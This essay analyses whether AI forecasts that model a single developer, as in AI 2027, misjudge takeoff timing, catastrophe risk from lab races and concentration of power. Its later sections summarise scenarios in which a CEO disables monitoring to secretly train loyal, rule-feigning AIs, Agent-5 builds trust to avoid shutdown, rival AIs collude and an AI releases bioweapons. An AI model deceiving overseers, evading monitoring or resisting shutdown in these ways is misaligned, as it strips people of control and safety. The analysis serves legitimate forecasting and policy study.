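Some critics of AI 2027 think that AGI will come from an ecosystem of firms that depend on one another, and that a story about one firm makes progress look too easy. OpenBrain's executives make nearly all the important decisions until the American government steps in. A real developer that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, which takes up its leaders' time and lets investors see what it is doing. Compute may be even harder to get than money. OpenAI has depended on Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank for data centres or the capital to build them, and such a partner could delay an expansion or attach conditions to it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute developers use from the compute they own, because some mainly rent it.

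The critics also doubt that one developer could earn enough. In FutureSearch's path to $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027, OpenBrain charges $20,000 a month for a research agent and $10,000 for a software engineer. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much if rivals less than a year behind sold something similar for less. FutureSearch also compared OpenBrain with other fast-growing companies, including ByteDance, whose revenue grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in six years. But ByteDance could add users at very little cost, whereas every answer from an AI model uses compute. A developer with less revenue buys less compute and runs fewer experiments, so its models improve more slowly and it has less to sell.

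During takeoff, this might delay a developer by months rather than years. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research share from 50% to 25% to serve more customers takes 22.1 months instead of 18. If the lab keeps its research share but its compute doubles only once a year, the same equation gives 22.5 months. Even if its compute stopped growing, it would finish in just under 32 months. The objection is stronger for the years before takeoff, when the developer has to pay for several rounds of larger data centres before AI can do most of its research.

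Dean's projections allocate 28% of the leading company's compute to customers in 2026 and 13% at the end of 2027. Because total compute grows so fast, the customers' portion still rises from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 1.95 million. That answers the complaint that OpenBrain leaves its customers too little compute, but only if it can pay for all the new compute, which the critics doubt.

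Boards and investors also have few chances to intervene in a takeoff that lasts a year. The critics accept that a chief executive could act fairly freely for that long, and they expect a company with rapidly improving models to have little trouble raising money. Investors who fear a rival may press a company to hurry. A dispute that delays one company need not delay the frontier, since another company can get there first, but a model with only one developer can't represent this.

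Revenue so far in 2026 is evidence against the objection. If the press reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic both passed an annualised $50 billion by September, a level that Dean expected the leading company to reach at the end of the year. Competition with each other and with Google did not keep prices or sales low enough to prevent this. Revenue for the whole year is less clear, because the forecast for Anthropic is above Dean's projection for the leader and OpenAI's own forecast is below it.

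The rest of the critics' argument could still be right even if revenue is high. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue kept up with the scenario while capabilities fell behind it, so money did not turn into progress as quickly as Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected. A company can also earn more by giving customers more of its compute, which leaves less for research. To test that part of the objection, a forecaster would need to know how each company divides its compute between customers and research.

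### Which errors make dates too early and which too late

Errors about the number of developers are much smaller than some other errors in these forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic report that a mistake in their code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, which moved one model's median by about nine months. The AI Futures Project moved its median for automated coding by three to five years when it rebuilt its model, mainly because it changed how the model represented AI's help with research. Sarma and colleagues want independent reviewers to test the core assumptions of takeoff models, and replacing one developer with three would be a fairly easy test to add.

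Authors put dates too early when they give one developer the compute of several that will stay separate, combine the best results of different companies, leave out investors and customers, or apply one company's multiplier to other companies' research. They put dates too late when they model a typical company although the question is when the first one will succeed, or when they count only the developer's own discoveries although it can also learn from its rivals.

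Some of these errors cancel out. Pooling three labs' compute shortened an 18-month takeoff to 12.5 months. If the labs were separate and their dates were independent, with an average of 18 months and a standard deviation of six, the first would arrive after 12.9 months on average. An author who wrongly merged them would therefore get almost the right date by accident. If the dates had a correlation of 0.75, the first lab would arrive after about 15.5 months, and the merged lab's date would be three months too early. An author who pooled the compute and then subtracted another five months for competition would count the other two labs twice and get about 7.5 months.

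## How one developer changes estimates of catastrophic risk

A forecaster who represents three AI companies as one composite removes the main reasons to race, along with two of the three companies that could cause a disaster. Three separate companies each gain by beating the others, and each endangers the others by hurrying. The composite has no rivals, so it gains nothing by finishing first, and it would bear the industry's entire loss if its AI caused a disaster.

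*AI 2027* preserves some of the race by including DeepCent, but the other American companies put almost no pressure on OpenBrain when it decides whether to stop using Agent-4.

### One chance of failure or several

Suppose each of three labs has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one catastrophe is enough to ruin everyone. If the labs' failures are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9³, or 73%, so the total risk is 27%. If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all three labs fail or none does, and the total risk is 10%.

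Real labs probably share some risks but not others. A flaw in a shared training method could affect all of them, whereas a careless test or a stolen model would be one lab's failure. Say there are three labs, with a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail and a 5.3% chance that any given lab fails for its own reasons. Each lab's risk is still about 10%, but the chance that at least one fails is about 19%.

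A composite developer's 10% risk could be the leading company's own risk or the risk for the whole industry. If it is the leader's own risk and its two rivals are equally dangerous, the industry's risk is between 10% and 27%. If it is the industry's risk, three independent labs would have only about 3.5% each. A reader who mistakes an industry-wide figure for one company's risk and then adds the rivals' risk counts the rivals twice.

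The risk over time depends on the sum of the labs' hazards. A lab's hazard is the rate per month at which it causes a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. One lab with a hazard of 1% a month has an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Three such labs have a combined hazard of 3% a month, which gives a 30% chance of a catastrophe within a year.

All this assumes that several labs run dangerous systems. If the first lab to build a very powerful AI could stop the others from building theirs, there would be only one chance of failure however many labs had started, though competition between them could still make that failure more likely.

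### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the winner's AI matters. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

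Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, a team gains little by cutting safety.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

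se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Adding teams raises this risk because each team becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose from building an unsafe AI, while a small cut in safety still improves its chances by the same amount.

In this model, a team with no rivals would win however many precautions it took, so it would take every precaution and the risk would be zero. Because all the risk comes from the race between teams, representing them as a single composite developer would reduce the estimated risk to zero.

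With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. When teams know their own capabilities, weak teams take extra risks to have a chance of winning. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. The leader can therefore be careful only if it is well ahead. This gives OpenBrain more room for caution than the real American companies, which are nearly level.

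Adding teams can reduce the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 5 and e = 0.5. The risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut safety and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. Lowering enmity (e) always reduces the risk. In the table's case of five teams with no information, halving e reduces it from 60% to 20%.

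In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once, and the model doesn't represent time. Forecasters therefore can't use it to estimate how much longer AI development would take if the teams stopped racing.

### Three labs in a model built for one

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan supplies a calendar. He takes his one-frontier model of takeoff and puts three competing labs into it. Catastrophe here means a loss of control over AI, and the hazard at any moment is

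λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

- F is the capability of the lab's best system.
- h(F) is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, which builds up month by month.
- k(F) is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, which builds up with each gain in capability.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level to 36% of what it would have been.

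Going slower gives researchers more time to learn before each new level, but it also keeps the lab's existing systems in use for longer. Whether delay lowers the risk depends on how productive safety research is. If that research produced no knowledge, delay would only increase the risk.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three companies. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a company worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who finish together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together. A head start of t months multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^(κt), with κ = 0.075.

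A lab's payoff is the product of three factors:

(chance that no lab causes a catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (3B × p + B)

T is the date the lab finishes, p is its chance of winning the prize, and r is its discount rate, 0.25% a month. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for research and keeps that share fixed throughout.

Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. If a common rule delays all three labs together, they lose only a month's discounting, since one of them still wins the prize. They should accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least r, or 0.25 percentage points.

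A lab that decides alone requires much more. The danger it creates threatens all three companies, but it counts only the threat to itself, a third of the total. Gan calls the uncounted part the hazard externality. The lab also gives up some of its chance at the prize by arriving later. With N labs, and with π as the prize's share of the industry's total value, it accepts a month of delay only if the cumulative hazard falls by at least

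Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75 + 7.5 = about 8.3 percentage points

That is 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

The effect on speed and risk is very large:

| Case | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count all the harm they do | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
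| Arriving early brings no advantage, but labs ignore harm to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that is best for the labs jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 37-month figure comes from putting 3.1% into Gan's equation for arrival dates, and the other figures are his own. The 5.8% figure is based on each lab spending 5% of its compute on safety. If every lab spent 25%, the risk under the best common rule would be 4.1%.

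With one developer (N = 1), the formula for the required reduction in hazard gives r, the same as under a common rule. A real monopolist in this model would therefore choose the 69-month takeoff. A forecast in which a composite developer gets through takeoff in 18 months gives it the speed of a racing lab without including the rivals that would cause it to race.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest

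If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If he first makes labs count the harm they do to others, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every private gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, were three times as large. Neither cause alone would make labs spend more than 3.1% of their compute on research.

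The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule reduces to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%. On that average, most of the gap comes from the harm that labs do not count.

If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, Gan's model does not need a contest to explain the race, because labs that ignore the harm to others and simply want their profits sooner would spend more than half their compute on research anyway. Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%. He reasonably argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these overall estimates, but companies act on the risk they believe in. If their executives think it is around 10%, the model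 can explain their speed without a contest.

### More labs, shared findings and one lab's restraint

Adding labs makes each one race harder. Two labs would spend 11% of their compute on research and finish in 27.7 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. With three labs, the probability rises to 75%. Four or five labs would spend 95% of their compute on research, the most they can after 5% goes to safety, and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% probability of catastrophe.

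These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. Gan divides that hazard equally among the labs, so each of the three racing labs has about a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each had a 75% chance and the labs failed independently, the total chance of a catastrophe would be 98%. In a second version, each lab's hazard stays fixed as others join. Labs may then do less research when there are more of them, but total risk still rises as the number of labs increases from one to five.

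Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its findings on capabilities at once, the labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone forcing them. Nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry towards danger and towards profit in the same proportion. A lab deciding for itself would therefore balance the two as the rule requires.

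Publishing research removes competition between labs only if they publish everything immediately. A lab that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and research kept private would restore the competition. The single-developer model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. It counts only the risk of losing control of AI, not the risk of misuse by people who learn how to build powerful systems.

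Restraint by one lab reduces the risk of catastrophe far less than a limit on all three. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The result is similar for a more moderate cut to 10%, where the probability is 68% if one lab makes the cut and 52% if all three do.

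Rivals may not slow down in response to one lab's restraint. Gan shows that, for small changes around an equal race among N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times B and speed up if it is worth less. With three labs the threshold is 3B, which is the value Gan gives the prize, so rivals would hardly react to a small act of restraint.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

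Nobody has measured the main inputs. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the number of labs all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, as does the estimate that independent assessors and a government cap on risk would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan uses that estimate to set the productivity of safety research.

Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research and chose κ to make this true. That choice is the main reason the contest accounts for so much of the incentive to race. He does show that, if a month's delay really removes 8.3 points of cumulative hazard, neither impatience nor indifference to others is enough to explain why labs move so fast.

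The fit fails when takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes labs settle on 50%. Some of the AI Futures Model's median takeoff times are shorter than that. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs facing a nine-month takeoff spend 95% of their compute on research and finish in seven months, with a risk of 77%.

The 69-month takeoff is harder to believe than the 18-month one. With compute doubling every six months, the labs would end the slow takeoff with about 2,900 times the compute they started with. Investors would probably not pay for this while the labs spent almost nothing on better models. Gan's model can't be used to work out how the labs would pay for it, because it leaves customers' payments out of their objective. The 30-month rule, which leaves a 47% risk, is more plausible.

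The paper is a preprint by a single author, Gan, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code. He says he checked all the output. Other researchers could test the result fairly easily because the main conditions are short formulas.

### Two other models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous. Gan gives each additional lab its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its part between speed and safety, and with more firms, more of the pool goes to speed.

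They also find that when the number of firms passes a certain threshold, all of them race, even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda's explanation, quoted by her university's public policy school, is that "other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 30, and a 70% chance of success, in which the winner gains 10. A firm with no rivals expects 7 − 9 = −2 from building AGI, so it should stop. If a rival will build AGI anyway, a firm expects −9 if it stays out and 3.5 − 9 = −5.5 if it joins with an even chance of winning, so joining is better. A single composite developer has no rivals and would stop, so a forecaster who used one would predict that nobody builds AGI.

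In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can allow firms to pursue both speed and safety. A composite developer's compute can double because each firm has twice as much or because there are twice as many firms, and these changes can have opposite effects on risk.

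The model gives more reason for optimism about restraint than Gan's does. According to UChicago Harris, if one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow only partly when a company slows down a lot, and hardly at all when it slows down a little. How real companies would respond depends on how valuable finishing first is compared with what a company keeps if it loses.

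*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change their development speed at any time, to anything from 0 to 1. Safety improves at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that current safety methods can handle. Above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

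A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Take the simple case in which the hazard is λ whenever capability is above the safe level. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one firm slows down, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more. This produces two thresholds:

| Hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | What the firms can do |
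|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | They cannot keep to a safe pace |
| Between the two thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | They may race or keep to a safe pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Constant racing is no longer stable |

Two firms that decided jointly would keep to the safe pace whenever the hazard was above 0.5. A composite developer would therefore wrongly predict the safe pace when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1 if the real firms are racing because each expects the other to. Faster progress in safety makes cooperation easier. With g = 0.9, the thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

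In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and the heads of other American AI companies voiced support. Firms in the middle range would want this, since each prefers a safe pace but can't secure it alone. The statements are only weak evidence that these companies are in that range, because a company can support a slowdown in public and keep racing.

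In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to maintain. If a firm deploys its systems six months after building them and g = 0.5, it can cheat for six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The results differ because the 2013 teams choose once and can't respond, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can threaten to race if they see a rival speed up. Real developers can respond, so the newer model is the better guide to whether outside evaluators should be allowed to see unreleased systems.

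The same difference explains why Gan expects voluntary pledges to fail. The labs in his model choose a research share and never revise it, so none of them can punish a rival that breaks a promise. He acknowledges that labs that can observe and respond to one another might choose different speeds.

### What happens when a policy changes the incentives

A forecaster can describe a race in progress reasonably well by giving a composite developer today's research speed, today's safety spending and an estimate of the danger. The forecast becomes unreliable when the forecaster changes a policy without updating the composite's behaviour.

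Economists know this mistake from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. Lucas argued that governments could not rely on this pattern to reduce unemployment by raising inflation, because workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and change the wages and prices they set. The pattern depended on how people had responded to past policies. To predict the effect of a new policy, an economist needs to work out how people would respond to it, given what they want and what they can do.

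Gan's results for safety research make it possible to measure the error. Suppose safety research becomes more productive. A composite with fixed behaviour continues to spend half its compute on research, while three racing labs respond to the lower danger by going faster:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs do not change their speed | Risk after racing labs respond |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the baseline | 86% | 89% |
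| Baseline | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times the baseline | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 51% | 59% |
| Twice the baseline | 32% | 44% |

The composite's risk matches the labs' only at the baseline, where Gan fitted the model. After any change from that baseline, the composite's risk is too low. Testing the composite against today's industry would not reveal this error.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Suppose the audits led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety. If labs still spent half their compute on research, the risk would fall to about 46%, based on interpolation between Gan's results. But racing labs would raise research to the remaining 75%, and the risk would be 54%.

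A pledge by one company produces a larger error. If the composite represents the leader, and the leader adopts the pace of the best common rule, a forecaster who models only one developer would conclude that the risk falls to about 6%. Gan's figure is 57% when two rivals are still racing.

One composite developer is enough for some policy questions. If a rule binds every lab to the same speed, a composite can represent them all. The forecaster can calculate how the rule changes the date and the risk, provided that the composite's hazard equals the whole industry's. But the forecaster still needs to model several developers to find out whether labs would follow a voluntary version of the rule.

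Lucas's criticism also applies to Gan's model, though less strongly. Its labs respond to incentives, but κ is fixed even though it depends on how customers reward the company that arrives first. A law that made it easy for customers to switch AI providers would probably lower κ. Gan finds that if κ were halved, three labs would take 29.4 months and the risk would be 49%. He cannot say which law would halve it, because he chose κ to match an assumed speed instead of measuring how customers behave.

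A forecaster who treats the United States as one developer with no rival can misjudge the effect of a rule, even one that binds every American lab. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that is six months behind and keeps racing. In its example, a cap on the leading country's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, which gives the follower time to build very capable systems of its own and catch up.

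## How one developer changes estimates of who gains power

A story about one leading company lends itself to a short argument about who will hold power once AI outperforms people. The argument is that the company's AI speeds up its research until its systems outclass all others and can therefore overcome any opposition. Whoever controls the company would then control the outcome, unless nobody controls its AI, in which case the AI would.

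In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few of the executives and officials in charge of OpenBrain reason this way. In November 2027 they fantasise about taking over the world, on the theory that "he who controls the army of superintelligences, controls the world". Both endings come close to the argument's conclusion, since AIs that nobody controls decide what happens to humanity in the race ending, and a committee could decide it in the slowdown ending.

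A forecast whose composite developer is far ahead assumes the first step of the argument, that one company has a large lead. The leading American companies have usually been about two months apart or less since 2025. Even if one company had a large lead, the rest of the argument would need its own support.

### From a lead in months to control over rivals

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text, has defended OpenBrain against critics who wanted several racing companies instead. He wrote that most industries have a technological leader, and that takeoff will be so fast that a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capabilities. The scenario's numbers support his argument, since OpenBrain's multiplier of about 50 in September 2027 makes a two-month lead equivalent to more than eight years of algorithmic research at the human pace.

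Gatlen quotes this reply in the essay *AI-2027 Response* and thinks the scenario applies it inconsistently. If a small lead is enough to eliminate Anthropic and Google DeepMind as competitors, it should also eliminate DeepCent, yet DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain throughout.

The plot partly accounts for secrets spreading between developers, since DeepCent steals Agent-2, but the American rivals steal nothing. If a spy can send OpenBrain's secrets to Beijing, some should also reach competitors in San Francisco, whose employees share houses with OpenBrain's.

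Gatlen gives further reasons to expect close American rivals. They can study OpenBrain's released models and hire its staff, and OpenBrain can't quickly hire many more elite researchers because there are so few. That shortage would matter less during takeoff, because by June 2027 most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful.

A lead in capabilities also doesn't guarantee control over a rival. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-5 is far beyond any human expert by mid-2028, while China's DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman at the start of the year. Agent-5 still makes a deal with DeepCent-2 so that both avoid a fight. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's Safer-4 is also stronger than DeepCent-2 but agrees to leave it part of the resources in space.

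DeepCent-2 can bargain because it has influence over a country with an army and nuclear weapons. Gatlen suggests that a weaker Chinese AI could persuade its government to threaten American labs or bomb their data centres. A weaker AI's power thus depends partly on how much damage it could do.

No American company has an army, and OpenBrain's American rivals must obey the same government it does. This is a better reason than the size of the lead for leaving them out of the story and keeping DeepCent. The rivals do have lawyers, lobbyists and allies in Congress, and they could publish evidence against OpenBrain, but the story hardly uses any of this.

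Even Agent-5 acts as if some opposition could stop it. In December 2027 it could plausibly stage a coup, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it spends the next two years gaining officials' trust and building factories. *AI 2027* explains on a notes page that Agent-5 prioritizes reliability over speed because humans still have nuclear weapons and more physical resources.

### Which developers merge in the story

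Until November 2027, the American rivals are still in business, but the scenario says little about them to keep the story short. Their later absence in the slowdown ending reflects a prediction that they will stop being independent.

| Part of the story | What happens to the other developers | Compute of the main developer |
|---|---|---|
| China, mid-2026 to August 2027 | They share ideas, then models and data centres, and the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent | Almost 50% of China's AI compute, rising to about 75% |
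| United States, August 2027 | The White House makes a contingency plan to give their data centres to OpenBrain | 20% of the world's, or 50% if it carries out the plan |
| United States, slowdown ending | The President in effect closes the five strongest AGI projects, and their leaders and many of their staff join OpenBrain | Rises from 20% to 50% of the world's |
| United States, race ending | The story mentions no merger | No figure after August's 20% |

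A forecaster who treats OpenBrain as the whole American industry from the start overestimates its compute. American companies together have 70% of the world's AI compute, and OpenBrain has 29% of that American total before the merger and 71% after it. According to the notes, the merger leaves out the remaining chips because they are scattered among small sites, do critical work or are too hard to secure.

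Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step of the scenario was the team's best guess at what would happen next. This description fits the race ending, which the team wrote first. For the slowdown ending, the team asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The American merger appears only in the slowdown ending, so the team was not predicting it as the most likely outcome.

The merger also has a specific cause in the plot. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, and replaces it with Safer-1, which speeds it up barely 20-fold. DeepCent begins to catch up, so the President moves the rivals' compute to OpenBrain to protect its lead. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 and its lead, so the government has less reason to force a merger.

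The President relies on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the American government direct private industry for national defence. But the merger also depends on the consent of the rival companies' leaders. In return for a place in the project, they accept token payments for their chips and don't sue. According to the notes, the transfer would be a political and legal nightmare if they resisted.

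Gatlen expects resistance, because Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have too much political influence for a government to favour one of their competitors. According to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026), the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the same law in February 2026 to obtain unrestricted military use of its Claude models, and Anthropic's chief executive answered with a public letter. The dispute is only weak evidence for a merger, because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models, not to give Anthropic's data centres to a rival.

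In the slowdown ending, the merger concentrates compute, but a committee shares control over it. The committee, which runs OpenBrain, comes to include five to ten technology executives, some of them from the former rivals, and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the rules the AIs follow. Every member can read everyone's conversations with the AIs, which makes it hard for any member to use an AI to plot against the others.

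However, Congress and others outside the committee can no longer turn to an independent American developer for a second opinion or a different AI.

AI 2027 has one dominant developer and an AI that obeys its owners, but it leaves open how the committee uses its power and therefore who rules. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress, which could demand a share of control. Others might remove their opponents and keep power indefinitely, perhaps because they fear that a more open government would discover their past crimes.

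### A chief executive who takes over in secret

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), Alex Kastner of the AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which one man determines who gains power. In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He asks his private copy of Agent-3, which never refuses his requests and keeps no record of them, whether it could secretly train the company's AIs to be loyal to him. It replies that it probably could if he disabled some of the monitoring and gave it access to certain databases and chips.

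In August, OpenBrain's chief executive tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies, and they grant him the permissions he still lacks. Copies of Agent-3 then train the company's AIs on doctored data, so Agent-4 appears to follow the company's rules but really serves him.

Later that year the President creates an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses most of his formal authority. By then this hardly matters, because Agent-4 is loyal to him. When other members consider seizing power, Agent-4 exaggerates the dangers and talks them out of it. It also makes sure that its successor, Agent-5, is loyal to the chief executive.

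Kastner lists the assumptions behind this story. The first two are that developers can give an AI the goals they intend and that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. He admits that these are in tension. The others are that the chief executive is hungry for power and that one company and one country have a commanding lead. If several teams stayed close to one another, Kastner writes, a single group would find it harder to act alone against government and civil society.

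The chief executive could corrupt his own company's AIs without that lead, since every step up to Agent-4 takes place inside OpenBrain. The lead protects him afterwards, because the government has no comparable AI from another company. If it had one, it could have Agent-4 examined by a system he doesn't control, and it could shut Agent-4 down without giving up advanced AI altogether.

Assuming AIs don't take over, members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%. Someone who thinks AI takeover has a 40% chance would multiply these figures by 0.6, which gives 1.2% to 12% overall. Including takeovers by small groups would raise these figures.

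More companies also means more chief executives who might try. Suppose that any given chief executive has a 5% chance of trying, and that an attempt succeeds 80% of the time when one company is far ahead. The risk is then 4%. With three equal companies whose heads decide independently, the risk is lower only if the rivals cut an attempt's chance of success to below about 27%. (The numbers are invented, but they show that rivals have to be able to stop a takeover, and that it isn't enough for them to exist.)

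*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that calls for more scenarios with several centres of power, argues that people will compete fiercely to control a single dominant organisation and that the most ruthless will often win. It adds that one organisation will probably test its AI less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so the AI could deceive it more easily.

### Whether everyone else stands still

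Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the claim that the strongest AI can overcome any opposition. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and a world with that much medical progress should be much harder to attack with a disease.

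In the race ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills most people within hours of triggering them. Buterin estimates what technologies already under development could do against an airborne disease:

- cleaner indoor air could cut transmission fourfold
- rapid testing, so that infected people know to isolate, could cut it threefold
- a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5

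Together these come to 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, which Buterin reckons would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a weapon to spread unnoticed.

He is similarly optimistic about hacking. A superintelligent AI could find many flaws in today's software, but if software companies had such AIs too, they could find and fix the flaws before release. People could guard against persuasion by having their own AI check what the stronger one tells them. Their AI could be a great help even if it were somewhat less intelligent.

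Buterin thinks an AI that already has a powerful position might not attack if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing, so people wouldn't need to be able to win a war against it. He doesn't claim that they would win, and he admits that his medical defences wouldn't work against tiny killer drones or mirror life, an artificial form of life that could destroy the biosphere.

Buterin's complaint that everyone else stands still is fair for ordinary people but not for China, which has a superhuman AI and an army of robots by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. But in the race ending, no second-strongest AI is left by then, because Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have jointly designed Consensus-1 and persuaded both countries to replace the two AIs with it.

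By that time people also get their medicines, factories and advice from AIs that intend to betray them, so the defences would have to come from an AI that had no part in the deal. Buterin recognises that his defences work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control all the local authorities responsible for security, can't hack every country's defences at once, and doesn't dominate the information people receive. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether independent AIs would survive until 2030, which is unlikely in a scenario with only two powerful developers.

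The two views lead to different policies. If one AI will inevitably dominate, the sensible aim is for a responsible company to build it and align it. If defence is possible, helping one company get far ahead could be dangerous, because nobody could resist its AI if it turned out to be misaligned. Buterin wants to slow the most advanced AI, perhaps through a treaty on hardware, while spreading existing capabilities more widely. He doesn't think publishing a model openly justifies speeding up frontier development.

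Spreading capabilities also carries risks. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists more groups able to make biological weapons, constant attempts at takeover, and situations in which acting in self-interest leaves everyone worse off. But an approaching monopoly could also start a war. In the slowdown ending, China considers attacking because it fears that OpenBrain's compute will give America a permanent lead.

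### Whether rival AIs would cooperate against people

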